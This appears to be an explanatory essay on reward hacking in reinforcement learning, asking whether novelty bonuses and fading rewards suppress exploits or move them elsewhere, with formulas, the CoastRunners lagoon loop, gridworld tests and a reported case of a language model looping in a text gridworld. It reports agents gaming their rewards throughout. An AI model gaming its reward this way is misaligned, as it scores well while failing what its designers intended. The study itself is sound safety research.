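# Do Novelty Bonuses and Fading Rewards Suppress Reward Hacking or Relocate It?

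## Reward hacking, novelty bonuses and fading rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that tended to precede high rewards. Designers intend the reward to represent something they want, such as a finished race or a clean room, but the match is rarely exact. Programs often find an unintended behaviour that scores well and keep repeating it, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

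Designers can try to curb reward hacking by giving a program extra reward for behavior it has seldom tried, or by reducing the reward each time it repeats itself. Either method should make it harder for the program to keep earning reward from a single trick. But the program may switch to another trick, and the novelty bonus is itself a reward that it can exploit. It is still an open question whether these methods eliminate reward hacking or only move it, and few experiments have tested this directly.

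### How a program learns from reward

The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state (in a racing game, the position and heading of every boat). The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and pays out a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a set of probabilities: in this state, steer left 70 percent of the time. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards over a run, with later ones counting for less:

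$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now, so discounting reduces the value of reaching a distant finishing line relative to collecting a few points nearby.

Apart from the discount, the thousandth reward for hitting a target adds as much to the return as the first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) expresses a policy's value as a sum over all combinations of state and action, with the reward for each combination multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits it. An agent that can make a rewarded event happen again can therefore collect the full reward again. Novelty bonuses and fading rewards are both meant to change this.

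### Task reward and intended goal

The task reward is the reward that designers write and train the agent on, and the intended goal is what they want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) deliberately separates the two in small grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a reward function that the agent receives and a "performance function" that it never sees, which scores what the designers want. This hidden score exists only because someone built the puzzle. Leike and colleagues note that in real applications it is merely implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

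Reward hacking means getting a high task reward in a way that fails the intended goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework instead of learning the material. In one of their cases, a simulated robot had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The task reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot earned it by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes.

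There is a formal version. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{while}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under each. Suppose a homeowner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the robot's reward covers only the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner would have said 1 and 2. If the reward covers attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists. That sounds encouraging, but the robot there has only a handful of fixed cleaning plans. Once policies can mix actions with any probabilities at all, Skalse and colleagues prove, two reward functions avoid reversals only if one of them is constant, which is to say useless for training. So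 nearly every practical reward is hackable in principle, and what matters is whether training ever gets to the bad part. (Their theorem concerns rewards that depend on the current state and action. A payment that depends on how often the agent has been somewhere falls outside its letter, though one can often bring it back in by treating the history as part of the state.)

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, by comparing the agent with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. Under this definition, an agent hacks its reward only if it does worse on the true goal than the reference policy does. This excludes an agent that games its score a little but still drives better than people do. The looser definition is more useful for asking whether exploits move around, because it applies to single behaviours, but the stricter one is a reminder that some exploits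 do little harm.

### The boat in the lagoon

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people understand to be about finishing quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

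The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way on the track and never finished the race. Its score was still about 20 percent higher on average than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. Jack Clark wrote the original post with Dario Amodei. Nine years later, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled that the boat kept circling "in perpetuity" and argued that a language model with a confusing reward for helpfulness is in the same position.

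The loop depended on the environment as well as the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewarding an agent for items along a path is a reasonable way to get it to follow the path, unless the items reappear. With no lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the boat would probably not have gone in circles. The paper describes a similar loop in the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of those units could regrow their shields, so the agents learned to hold off killing them, let the shields recover, and damage them again.

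Lock-in occurs when an agent settles on one exploit and stops trying alternatives. It results from ordinary learning. An untrained policy acts almost at random and eventually stumbles on a behaviour that earns reward. Training makes that behaviour more likely, so the agent tries other behaviours less often and gathers less and less evidence about the rewards available elsewhere in the environment. Amodei and colleagues write that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

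An agent can stay in a loop because the loop earns the most reward or because the agent stopped exploring too early, and these problems need different fixes. The CoastRunners loop outscored any normal finish, so even an agent that had explored the whole course would have earned more by looping in the lagoon. In Boat Race, the grid version that Leike and colleagues built, the agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the hidden score counts net clockwise progress around the track. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much reward as driving laps, but no more.

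Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these grids into text and gave them to language models without describing the goal. In one Boat Race run, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell into a two-cell loop after step 36 and continued even though its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation. Across all runs, GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 points of task reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an Alibaba model that completed actual laps, averaged 24.07. Çağatan and Zhao count the loop as reward hacking, but it looks at least as much like a failure to search, since the model did poorly on both the visible and hidden scores. Smaller models that they trained on the grids also settled into locally rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones.

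More exploration could in principle help an agent that stopped searching too early. But if an exploit yields the highest reward, exploring more can't help unless it also changes the rewards.

### Paying for novelty

A novelty bonus is a reward on top of the task reward for states or behaviours the agent has seldom met. The simplest form counts visits:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

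Here $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, including the current visit, and $\beta$ scales the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Researchers often call such bonuses intrinsic rewards because they depend on the agent's experience rather than on success at the task.

In CoastRunners, the novelty bonus for being in the lagoon would soon shrink to almost nothing, while the unexplored course would still earn a large one, so the agent would have an incentive to leave. But the three targets would still give their full reward, and the bonus along the course would also shrink once the agent had explored it.

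With a curiosity reward, the agent predicts what it will see next and earns reward when the prediction is wrong. Familiar places become predictable, so the reward fades there, much as a count bonus does. But no agent can learn to predict a fair coin, so coin flips keep earning reward however many it sees. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this fault to confusing what the agent has yet to learn with what is random, and notes that some intrinsic rewards therefore need not diminish with familiarity. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an earlier result in which a curious agent became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images.

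Counting doesn't automatically avoid this. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off, and playing, which keeps the display showing digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule the display follows, so it learns nothing by watching. Still, for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the paper's count-based bonus skips the inspection, because the changing display spreads the agent's observations over more labels and keeps the counts lower. Rewards for surprise also favour the display, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. These results concern the best policies under each reward, not what a particular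 training run would find, so bad luck or short training can't explain them.

### Paying less for repetition

Reward decay leaves novelty alone and cuts the task reward itself. Each time the same event recurs, its reward shrinks by a constant factor:

$$r_k = \lambda^{k}\, r_{\text{task}}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

where $k$ is the number of times the event has already happened. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the eleventh hit on a target pays about 35 percent of the first, the fiftieth pays under 1 percent, and the whole endless series is worth no more than ten first hits. Another name for this is habituation, after the way animals stop responding to a harmless stimulus that keeps coming back. At the extreme, $\lambda = 0$, each event pays once and never again.

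Designers may also want a faded reward to regain its value after a period without use. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a similar mechanism. Its agent has three needs (to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors) that grow a little at every step, and it gets reward by relieving them. Once the agent satisfies a need, that need gives no more reward until it grows back. Recovery keeps a good behaviour from becoming permanently worthless, but it can also make an old exploit worth revisiting.

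Decay directly reduces the reward for an exploit, which a novelty bonus leaves unchanged, so it has some chance of suppressing the exploit even when it is the highest-scoring behaviour. But decay also reduces the reward for good behaviour that repeats. A boat that completes laps as intended, for example, passes the same targets on every lap.

The effect of decay then depends on the similarity measure, the rule for whether two behaviours count as the same. Suppose someone had tried decay on CoastRunners. If the rule counted hits on each target separately, the rewards for the three targets in the lagoon would fade and the boat would have to go elsewhere, perhaps along the course, perhaps to another cluster of reappearing targets. If the rule treated every target hit as one kind of event, the reward for racing would fade along with the reward for circling. If it compared raw screens, very little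 would fade, because the flames on a burning boat never look quite the same twice. A novelty bonus has the same weakness, since $N(s)$ also needs a rule for what counts as the same state, and a bonus based on raw screens would reward the boat for being on fire.

### Task exploits and bonus exploits

The papers use "reward hacking" for two different things. The first is a task exploit, in which the agent games the reward that the designers wrote for the task, as OpenAI's boat did. The second is a bonus exploit, in which the agent optimizes an added exploration reward at the expense of playing the game properly. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this second sense, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* likewise refers to the "hacking" of intrinsic rewards. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, an agent playing Pokémon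 Red earned reward for unfamiliar screens and stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing them.

Nobody is misusing the term. Krakovna and colleagues define the task specification broadly enough to include auxiliary rewards, and on their definition both cases are specification gaming. Metoyer also calls it reward hacking when an agent "farms" its needs, for example by dropping a key and picking it up again because each pick-up pays. (Metoyer keeps farming apart from tampering, where the agent interferes with the reward channel itself, in this case by pressing a button that resets its needs. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking.)

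The distinction matters because raising $\beta$ makes a familiar task exploit less attractive relative to everything new, but makes a bonus exploit more attractive. One study might therefore report that novelty bonuses reduce reward hacking and another that they cause it, and both could be right. If the boat left its lagoon to collect novelty bonuses by watching the waves, it would stop exploiting the task reward but still not finish the race.

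Fading the reward for repeated behavior adds no new reward for an agent to exploit. But an agent can still vary an exploit just enough that it doesn't count as a repeat under the similarity measure, and collect the full reward again. This is still a task exploit, because the agent is collecting the task reward.

### Telling suppression from relocation

A remedy suppresses exploitation if the agent exploits less overall. It relocates exploitation if the agent uses one exploit less often but replaces it with others, so the total doesn't fall. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs the share of behaviour that uses any exploit, the number of distinct exploits, and the hidden score.

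The table compares three invented outcomes for an agent that spends each episode either on an exploit, for a hidden score of 0, or on the intended task, for a score of 1. In the first outcome, the agent uses a single exploit in 90 percent of episodes. In the second, it uses nine exploits, each in 10 percent of episodes. In the third, it uses one exploit in 10 percent of episodes. In all three, it does the intended task the rest of the time. The final column gives the entropy of the agent's behaviour, a standard measure of variety that is higher when episodes spread more evenly over more behaviours.

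| Outcome | Share that exploits | Distinct exploits | Average hidden score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit at 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Nine exploits at 10% each | 90% | 9 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| One exploit at 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Entropy measures how varied an agent's behavior is, but it doesn't show whether that behavior is reward hacking. The agent with nine exploits has much higher entropy than the agent that uses one exploit 90 percent of the time, yet it is exactly as bad. The agent locked into one exploit has the same entropy as the near-perfect agent, because both do one thing nine times out of ten.

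Tracking only the original exploit is no better. Suppose a remedy reduces that exploit from 90 percent of the agent's behavior to 10 percent. The drop is the same whether the other 80 points went to the intended task or to eight new exploits. Real results will often show partial suppression with some relocation, where the total share of exploits falls somewhat and a few new ones appear.

The share can mislead too. An agent that wanders about aimlessly exploits nothing and achieves nothing. Metoyer's labels allow for this. For agents in key-and-door mazes, Metoyer records how often they solve the maze and, separately, labels their behaviour: farming if they collect more than five paid repeats per episode, prolonging if the typical episode runs to the time limit, failing otherwise. An agent can move from farming to failing without solving a single maze more. And any such labels cover only the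 exploits that someone thought to look for. A new one may go unlabelled, in which case the hidden score is the only place where it shows up. The number of distinct exploits is the softest of the measures, since it depends on how finely one divides them. (Is circling the lagoon the other way round a new exploit?)

Even the hidden score has to be checked against what the agent did. One of the grids that Çağatan and Zhao used tests whether an agent will let itself be shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.27 there, against an approximate maximum of 40, but it had mistaken the tile that triggers the shutdown for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

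## Theory: what a novelty bonus changes in the best policy

While a novelty bonus lasts, the agent maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best for task reward alone. The way designers compute the bonus determines how long it lasts and which behaviours lose it at the same time.

### From counts to random networks

The simplest method keeps a table. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent that records how often it has taken each action $a$ in each state $x$, and then plans with

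$$V(x) = \max_{a}\left[\hat R(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(x') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right]$$

Here $V(x)$ is the best return the agent expects from state $x$, $\hat R$ is the average reward it has observed, and $x'$ is the next state. The value of the next state includes the bonuses beyond it, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the bonus roughly tracks how wrong the agent's estimates could still be. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that an agent whose bonus shrinks as fast as $1/N$ explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

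Tables stop working in large environments. An agent playing a video game almost never sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count stays at zero or one. Bellemare and colleagues replace the table with a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be a screen's probability just before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ its probability just after. For a familiar screen the two are almost equal. The pseudo-count $\hat N$ is the count that, out of some total $\hat n$, would have produced the same change:

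$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises its estimated probability from 0.02 to 0.03, its pseudo-count is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The bonus in the Atari experiments was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, so it would be about ten times as large in the first case as in the second.

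In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) go back to plain counting but count visits to groups of states. Their basic version, SimHash, turns each state into a list of numbers and records the sign of its dot product with each of $k$ random vectors. States with the same $k$ signs share one count $n$, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$. A larger $k$ separates more states.

Curiosity bonuses do without counts. If a forward model $\hat g$ predicts the next observation from the current state and action, the bonus is the size of its error:

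$$i_t = \lVert \hat g(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why prediction error might be high. Only the first, that the model has seen little similar data, is novelty. The others are that the outcome is random, that the model lacks information or is too simple, and that training failed to find a good fit.

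Burda and colleagues get around the second and third by having the agent predict something that is never random. They leave a neural network $f$ untrained, with random weights. A second network $\hat f$ is trained to reproduce the output of $f$ on the screens the agent sees, and the bonus is its remaining error, $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$. The output of $f$ is arbitrary but always the same for a given screen, so most of the error should come from too little training. They tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

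Random network distillation works because ordinary training doesn't generalise well enough to learn the random network exactly. A sufficiently good learner could do so, and the bonus would then be zero everywhere, including in places the agent had never been.

### What counts as the same

Each of these bonuses contains a similarity measure. In a table, it is the definition of a state, and in SimHash, it is the angle between two lists of numbers. In a density model or a predictor network, nobody specifies the measure explicitly, and it depends on how the network generalises from one screen to another.

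A novelty measure can be too coarse to fully distinguish different behaviours. Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their agent waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. During the second wait, the pseudo-count for reaching the top rose slightly although the chicken wasn't crossing, because screens with the chicken at the top and at the bottom share some structure. With a coarse enough measure, an agent that kept using an exploit would also reduce the novelty bonus for intended behaviour that looked similar.

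The opposite error matters more for exploits. Suppose a clock in the corner of the screen shows one of 100 values, and the measure is fine enough to tell them apart. Without the clock, an agent that visits one place $n$ times collects

$$\beta\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right) \approx 2\beta\sqrt{n}.$$

With the clock, the visits spread over 100 separate counts, and for large $n$ the total bonus is about $20\beta\sqrt{n}$, ten times what the agent earns for the same behaviour without the clock. In general, an irrelevant feature with $m$ equally common values multiplies the bonus by about $\sqrt m$. For much the same reason, the agent in the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues earns more bonus from the changing display than from the inspection.

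Tang and colleagues conclude that a good hash function has the right granularity and encodes information relevant to the task. Both are hard to achieve without already knowing the task, and distance between raw pixels provides neither. They also tried codes learned by an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them). These codes can capture more meaningful features, but they shift as the autoencoder keeps training, so a place the agent has visited thousands of times may get a new code with a count of zero. To keep the codes stable, Tang and colleagues suggest shortening them or slowing the autoencoder's training.

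### Two routes

Set these problems aside for a moment and suppose the agent counts perfectly. It chooses again and again between two routes, one with a task reward of 10 and the other with 6. It tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher value of

$$r + \frac{20}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $r$ is the route's task reward and $N$ is how often the agent has taken it so far. The worse route can win only while its bonus makes up the difference of 4. That requires $20/\sqrt{N} > 4$, or $N < 25$, so the agent takes the worse route at most 25 times, however long it runs. For a bonus of scale $\beta$ and a difference of $\Delta$ between the rewards, the limit is about $(\beta/\Delta)^2$.

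| Times on the better route | Times on the worse route |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 25 |

Now suppose the exploit is the worse route and the intended behaviour is the better one. Without a bonus, an agent that met the exploit first and expected no reward from the other route would repeat the exploit forever, a form of lock-in caused by too little exploration. With the bonus, it tries the other route, finds that it gives more reward, and uses the exploit at most 25 times.

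If the exploit gives a reward of 10 and the intended behaviour 6, the table stays the same, because the formula doesn't depend on which behaviour is intended. The agent now takes the *intended* route at most 25 times. Here the bonus can do harm, because it ensures that the agent finds the exploit. Without the bonus, the agent might have found the intended route first and stayed there, never discovering the exploit.

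The argument carries over to longer tasks, where an agent collects bonuses at every step. Suppose policy A earns $\Delta$ more task return than policy B, and the agent has already visited every state on B's path at least $m$ times. Discounting limits the bonuses that B can still collect to

$$\frac{\beta}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{m}}.$$

Once this is smaller than $\Delta$, A also beats B on the sum of task reward and bonus. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both $\beta$ and $\Delta$ equal to 1, that takes about 10,000 visits to each state. A bonus that vanishes with familiarity therefore eventually leaves the ranking of policies under the task reward unchanged. It can permanently stop an agent from using an exploit only if the intended behaviour earns more task reward than the exploit.

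CoastRunners fails this condition, so a boat with a vanishing bonus would have every reason to end up back in its lagoon.

Exact ties are a special case, because even a tiny bonus can then determine which policy is best. In the Boat Race grid, where the exploit ties with driving laps, a bonus that counted visits to tiles would probably favour the laps, because they spread the visits over more tiles. That would be luck, since the same bonus would favour the exploit if the exploit roamed around the grid and the intended behaviour were to stand still.

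### Several exploits

An agent can choose among five exploits that each give a reward of 10 and an intended route that gives 6. Among the exploits, the bonus is always highest for the one the agent has used least, so the agent rotates through them. In 10,000 choices, it uses each exploit about 1,996 times and takes the intended route 21 times, compared with 23 times if there were only one exploit.

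An agent with only one exploit available uses it in 99.8 percent of choices. If five are available, an experimenter who tracked one of them would see it in 20 percent of choices, but the total share of exploits would still be 99.8 percent. The hacking is relocated without being reduced, which follows directly from the rule the agent uses to choose.

The exploits need not give exactly the same reward. Another exploit with a reward of 9.9 would be only 0.1 below the best, so the agent could use it up to 40,000 times before abandoning it. Small differences in reward take a very long time to affect behaviour, and a training run may well end first.

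Even when the exploit earns less task reward than the intended route, the similarity measure can raise or remove the limit on its use. Suppose again that the exploit earns 6 and the intended route 10, but the exploit comes in 100 trivially different versions that the agent counts separately. The agent can try each version 25 times, so the limit rises from 25 uses to 2,500. If the supply of new versions never runs out, there is no limit, since the agent tries every new version at least once. The bonus keeps the exploit in use despite its lower task reward.

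### Added rewards that keep the best policy

Most of the theory about added rewards starts from a different worry, that the extra reward will distract the agent from the task. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recall a robot that was rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles near it. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. Both agents earned reward for making progress, lost nothing by undoing it, and could then repeat it for more reward.

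Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential at each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Take a state with potential 0 next to one with potential 5, and let $\gamma$ be 0.99. Stepping up pays 4.95. Stepping back costs 5, but it comes one step later and so counts for 4.95, and the round trip earns nothing. The same cancellation happens over a run of any length. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves only the two ends:

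$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the term for the final state shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policies don't change. In tasks that do end, the final state depends partly on the agent's actions, so its potential can change which policies are best. Designers usually set that potential to zero to prevent this.

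*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Any other reward for moving between states, apart from a rescaling of the task reward, changes the best policy in at least one environment, so it isn't safe to use without knowing more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews a later theorem that allows the potentials to change during training, provided each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reaches it.

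Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that an agent that learns a table of action values makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping reward or uses the potentials as its initial values. So a fixed potential acts as a first guess about which states are good. It affects where the agent explores early on, and experience then corrects it.

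Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this form. A count bonus is positive at every step, and the agent never has to give any of it back. Forbes and colleagues work out what this does in a small maze where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal worth 1. They add a bonus of $\alpha/n$, where $n$ counts visits to the same state within the current episode. Waiting for $t$ steps then beats heading straight for the goal if

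$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{\gamma}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{\gamma^{t-1}}{n+t}\right) > 1 - \gamma^t.$$

The left side is the bonus for staying put, and the right side is the reward lost by reaching the goal $t$ steps later. At one of the paper's settings, $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, a one-step delay loses 0.005 of reward, while standing still on a newly reached tile earns 0.0125. The agent does best to wait three steps before moving on. Because the counts reset every episode, this bonus never fades over training, and waiting remains part of the best policy.

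### Taking the bonus back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation, a method from Forbes and colleagues, fixes this by subtracting all of an episode's bonuses at the last step. If the agent has earned bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the last step carries a penalty of 1.75, plus a correction for discounting. The bonuses and penalty in every episode then add up to zero, so no policy can gain by collecting bonuses. The proof requires each bonus to depend only on what the agent has already done, which is true of count-based bonuses and random network distillation.

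Forbes and colleagues explain that a bonus worth nothing overall can still help because the penalty comes so late that the agent takes a long time to connect it with the bonuses. Meanwhile, the bonuses draw the agent into new places. The method therefore relies on the agent being slow to learn that the bonus is worthless. As a side effect, the agent may learn for a while that the ends of episodes are bad, and Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus from each step to reduce this.

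Generalized reward matching, from the same paper, lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, F_i\, m_{t,i}$$

The number $m_{t,i}$ is the fraction of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent loses at step $t$. For each bonus, these fractions must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the agent can't lose a bonus before receiving it. If the agent loses all the bonuses at the last step, the method is the same as potential-based intrinsic motivation. No bonus is left if the agent loses each one immediately. Forbes and colleagues prove that any potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can take this form. In practice, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that this method reduced bonus exploits in only some settings.

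Other methods achieve the same result. Policy-invariant explicit shaping multiplies the bonus by a factor that falls steadily to zero before training ends, regardless of how much the agent has explored. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) maximises task reward plus bonus, but only among policies that earn the maximum possible task reward. That maximum isn't known in advance, so the algorithm approximates this constraint during training.

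*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that adjusts the bonus only when the task reward and bonus together would favour an action that the task reward alone would not. The method checks this using the agent's own estimates of future task reward and future bonus. Unlike generalized reward matching, it lets some policies earn more total bonus than others. Forbes, Wang and colleagues developed it because the earlier safe methods did no better than plain random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

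Another result is close to the vanishing-bonus argument. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) defines the potential over everything the agent has experienced so far, instead of over its current state. According to Bahrpeyma, if this potential can only rise during training and has an upper limit, the return of the agent's policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best task return. One such potential is the number of different rooms the agent has ever entered. This number can't rise forever, so the extra reward for raising it runs out.

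### What the guarantees protect

All of these guarantees preserve the policies that earn the most task reward, whether or not the designers want them. In CoastRunners, a potential-based bonus would shift every policy's return from the same start by the same amount, so the loop would still outscore a normal race by exactly as much as before. A better guarantee therefore makes it more certain that an agent that learns well enough will end up with the highest-scoring exploit.

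When Forbes and colleagues write that their converted rewards can't be "hacked" by an agent that has reached an optimal policy, they mean only that such an agent won't sacrifice task reward to collect bonuses. This removes one place exploitation could move to, but it doesn't prevent exploits of the task reward. If the bonus still helps the agent explore, the agent may even find those exploits sooner.

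The usual way of scoring these methods also fails to distinguish exploits from real improvement. Tang and colleagues, for instance, train with the bonus but evaluate on the task reward alone, so an agent that discovers a new task exploit counts as improved.

### Limited training and neural networks

These arguments describe where learning ends up if it goes on long enough, but real training stops earlier. The example with two routes also assumes that a route gives its full reward from the first try, whereas many intended behaviours take practice. The agent can escape the exploit only if the intended behaviour eventually gives more reward, but even then it may give up too early. Suppose the exploit gives a reward of 6 at once, while the intended behaviour gives nothing for the first 200 tries and 10 after that. An agent that judges the intended behaviour by its rewards so far rates it 6 below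 the exploit, so it gives up after at most 12 tries. The bonus scale would have to be about 85 instead of 20 to keep the agent trying for all 200.

Short training can also help the designers. If the intended behaviour earns only slightly less reward than the exploit, the agent may still be dividing its time between them when training stops. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorems establish which policies are best, but not what the learner does in any finite time.

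Neural networks widen the gap between theory and practice. They estimate values from many past experiences at once, and when the bonus keeps changing, so do the values they are trying to learn. Many systems also store old experiences and train on them again, sometimes with outdated bonuses. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked with neural networks, although it makes no difference in the idealised theory.

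Even with a novelty bonus, an agent may not rotate among equally good options. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, put agents at the entrance to four separate corridors of lengths 40, 10, 30 and 10, with no task reward. An agent with random network distillation made about 70,000 visits to the second corridor and 26,000 to the fourth, but only about 200 to each of the two long ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a predictor network can forget a region while it trains on another, so that the old region looks new again and draws the agent back. An agent that used exact visit counts for the bonus and a neural network for the values spread its visits more evenly, with averages of 66,000, 8,000, 23,000 and 13,000, though runs differed a great deal. Some of this unevenness is expected, since a longer corridor has more states to visit. If the corridors were exploits, the agent with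 random network distillation would have mostly kept to one or two of them, either despite the bonus or because of it.

### Bonuses that never vanish

The vanishing-bonus argument depends on the bonus going to zero, and many bonuses don't. Some are designed in a way that keeps them from fading. Zhang and colleagues criticise methods that reward any large change in the agent's representation of its surroundings, because opening a door remains a large change however often the agent does it. Random outcomes, such as the coin flips described earlier, also keep a forward model's error high.

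Other bonuses persist because of details in how they work. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory of pseudo-counts requires the density model to learn more and more slowly. A simple model shows why. Suppose that after each observation it moves every probability a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way towards what it has just seen. Putting this into the pseudo-count formula gives

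$$\hat N = \rho\,\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ the pseudo-count can never pass 99, so the bonus never drops below about a tenth of $\beta$. A state's pseudo-count also falls to about 37 percent of its earlier value after 100 observations of other states, which raises its bonus by about 65 percent. The designers would have built in recovery unintentionally, and an agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by moving between a few familiar states. Burda and colleagues divide their bonus by a running estimate of how much returns from the bonus vary, to keep it on a consistent scale. To the extent that this estimate falls along with the bonus, the division scales the bonus back up.

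*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a persistent bonus may bias the agent away from the optimal policy. This could be an advantage when that policy is an exploit. In the example with two routes, a permanent extra reward of 5 for the intended behaviour would outweigh an exploit's advantage of 4. But the designers could add it only if they knew which route they wanted. A permanent novelty bonus rewards whatever keeps looking new under the similarity measure, which could be the intended behaviour, endless variations on the exploit, or a screen full of noise.

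## Theory and simulation: rewards that fade with repetition

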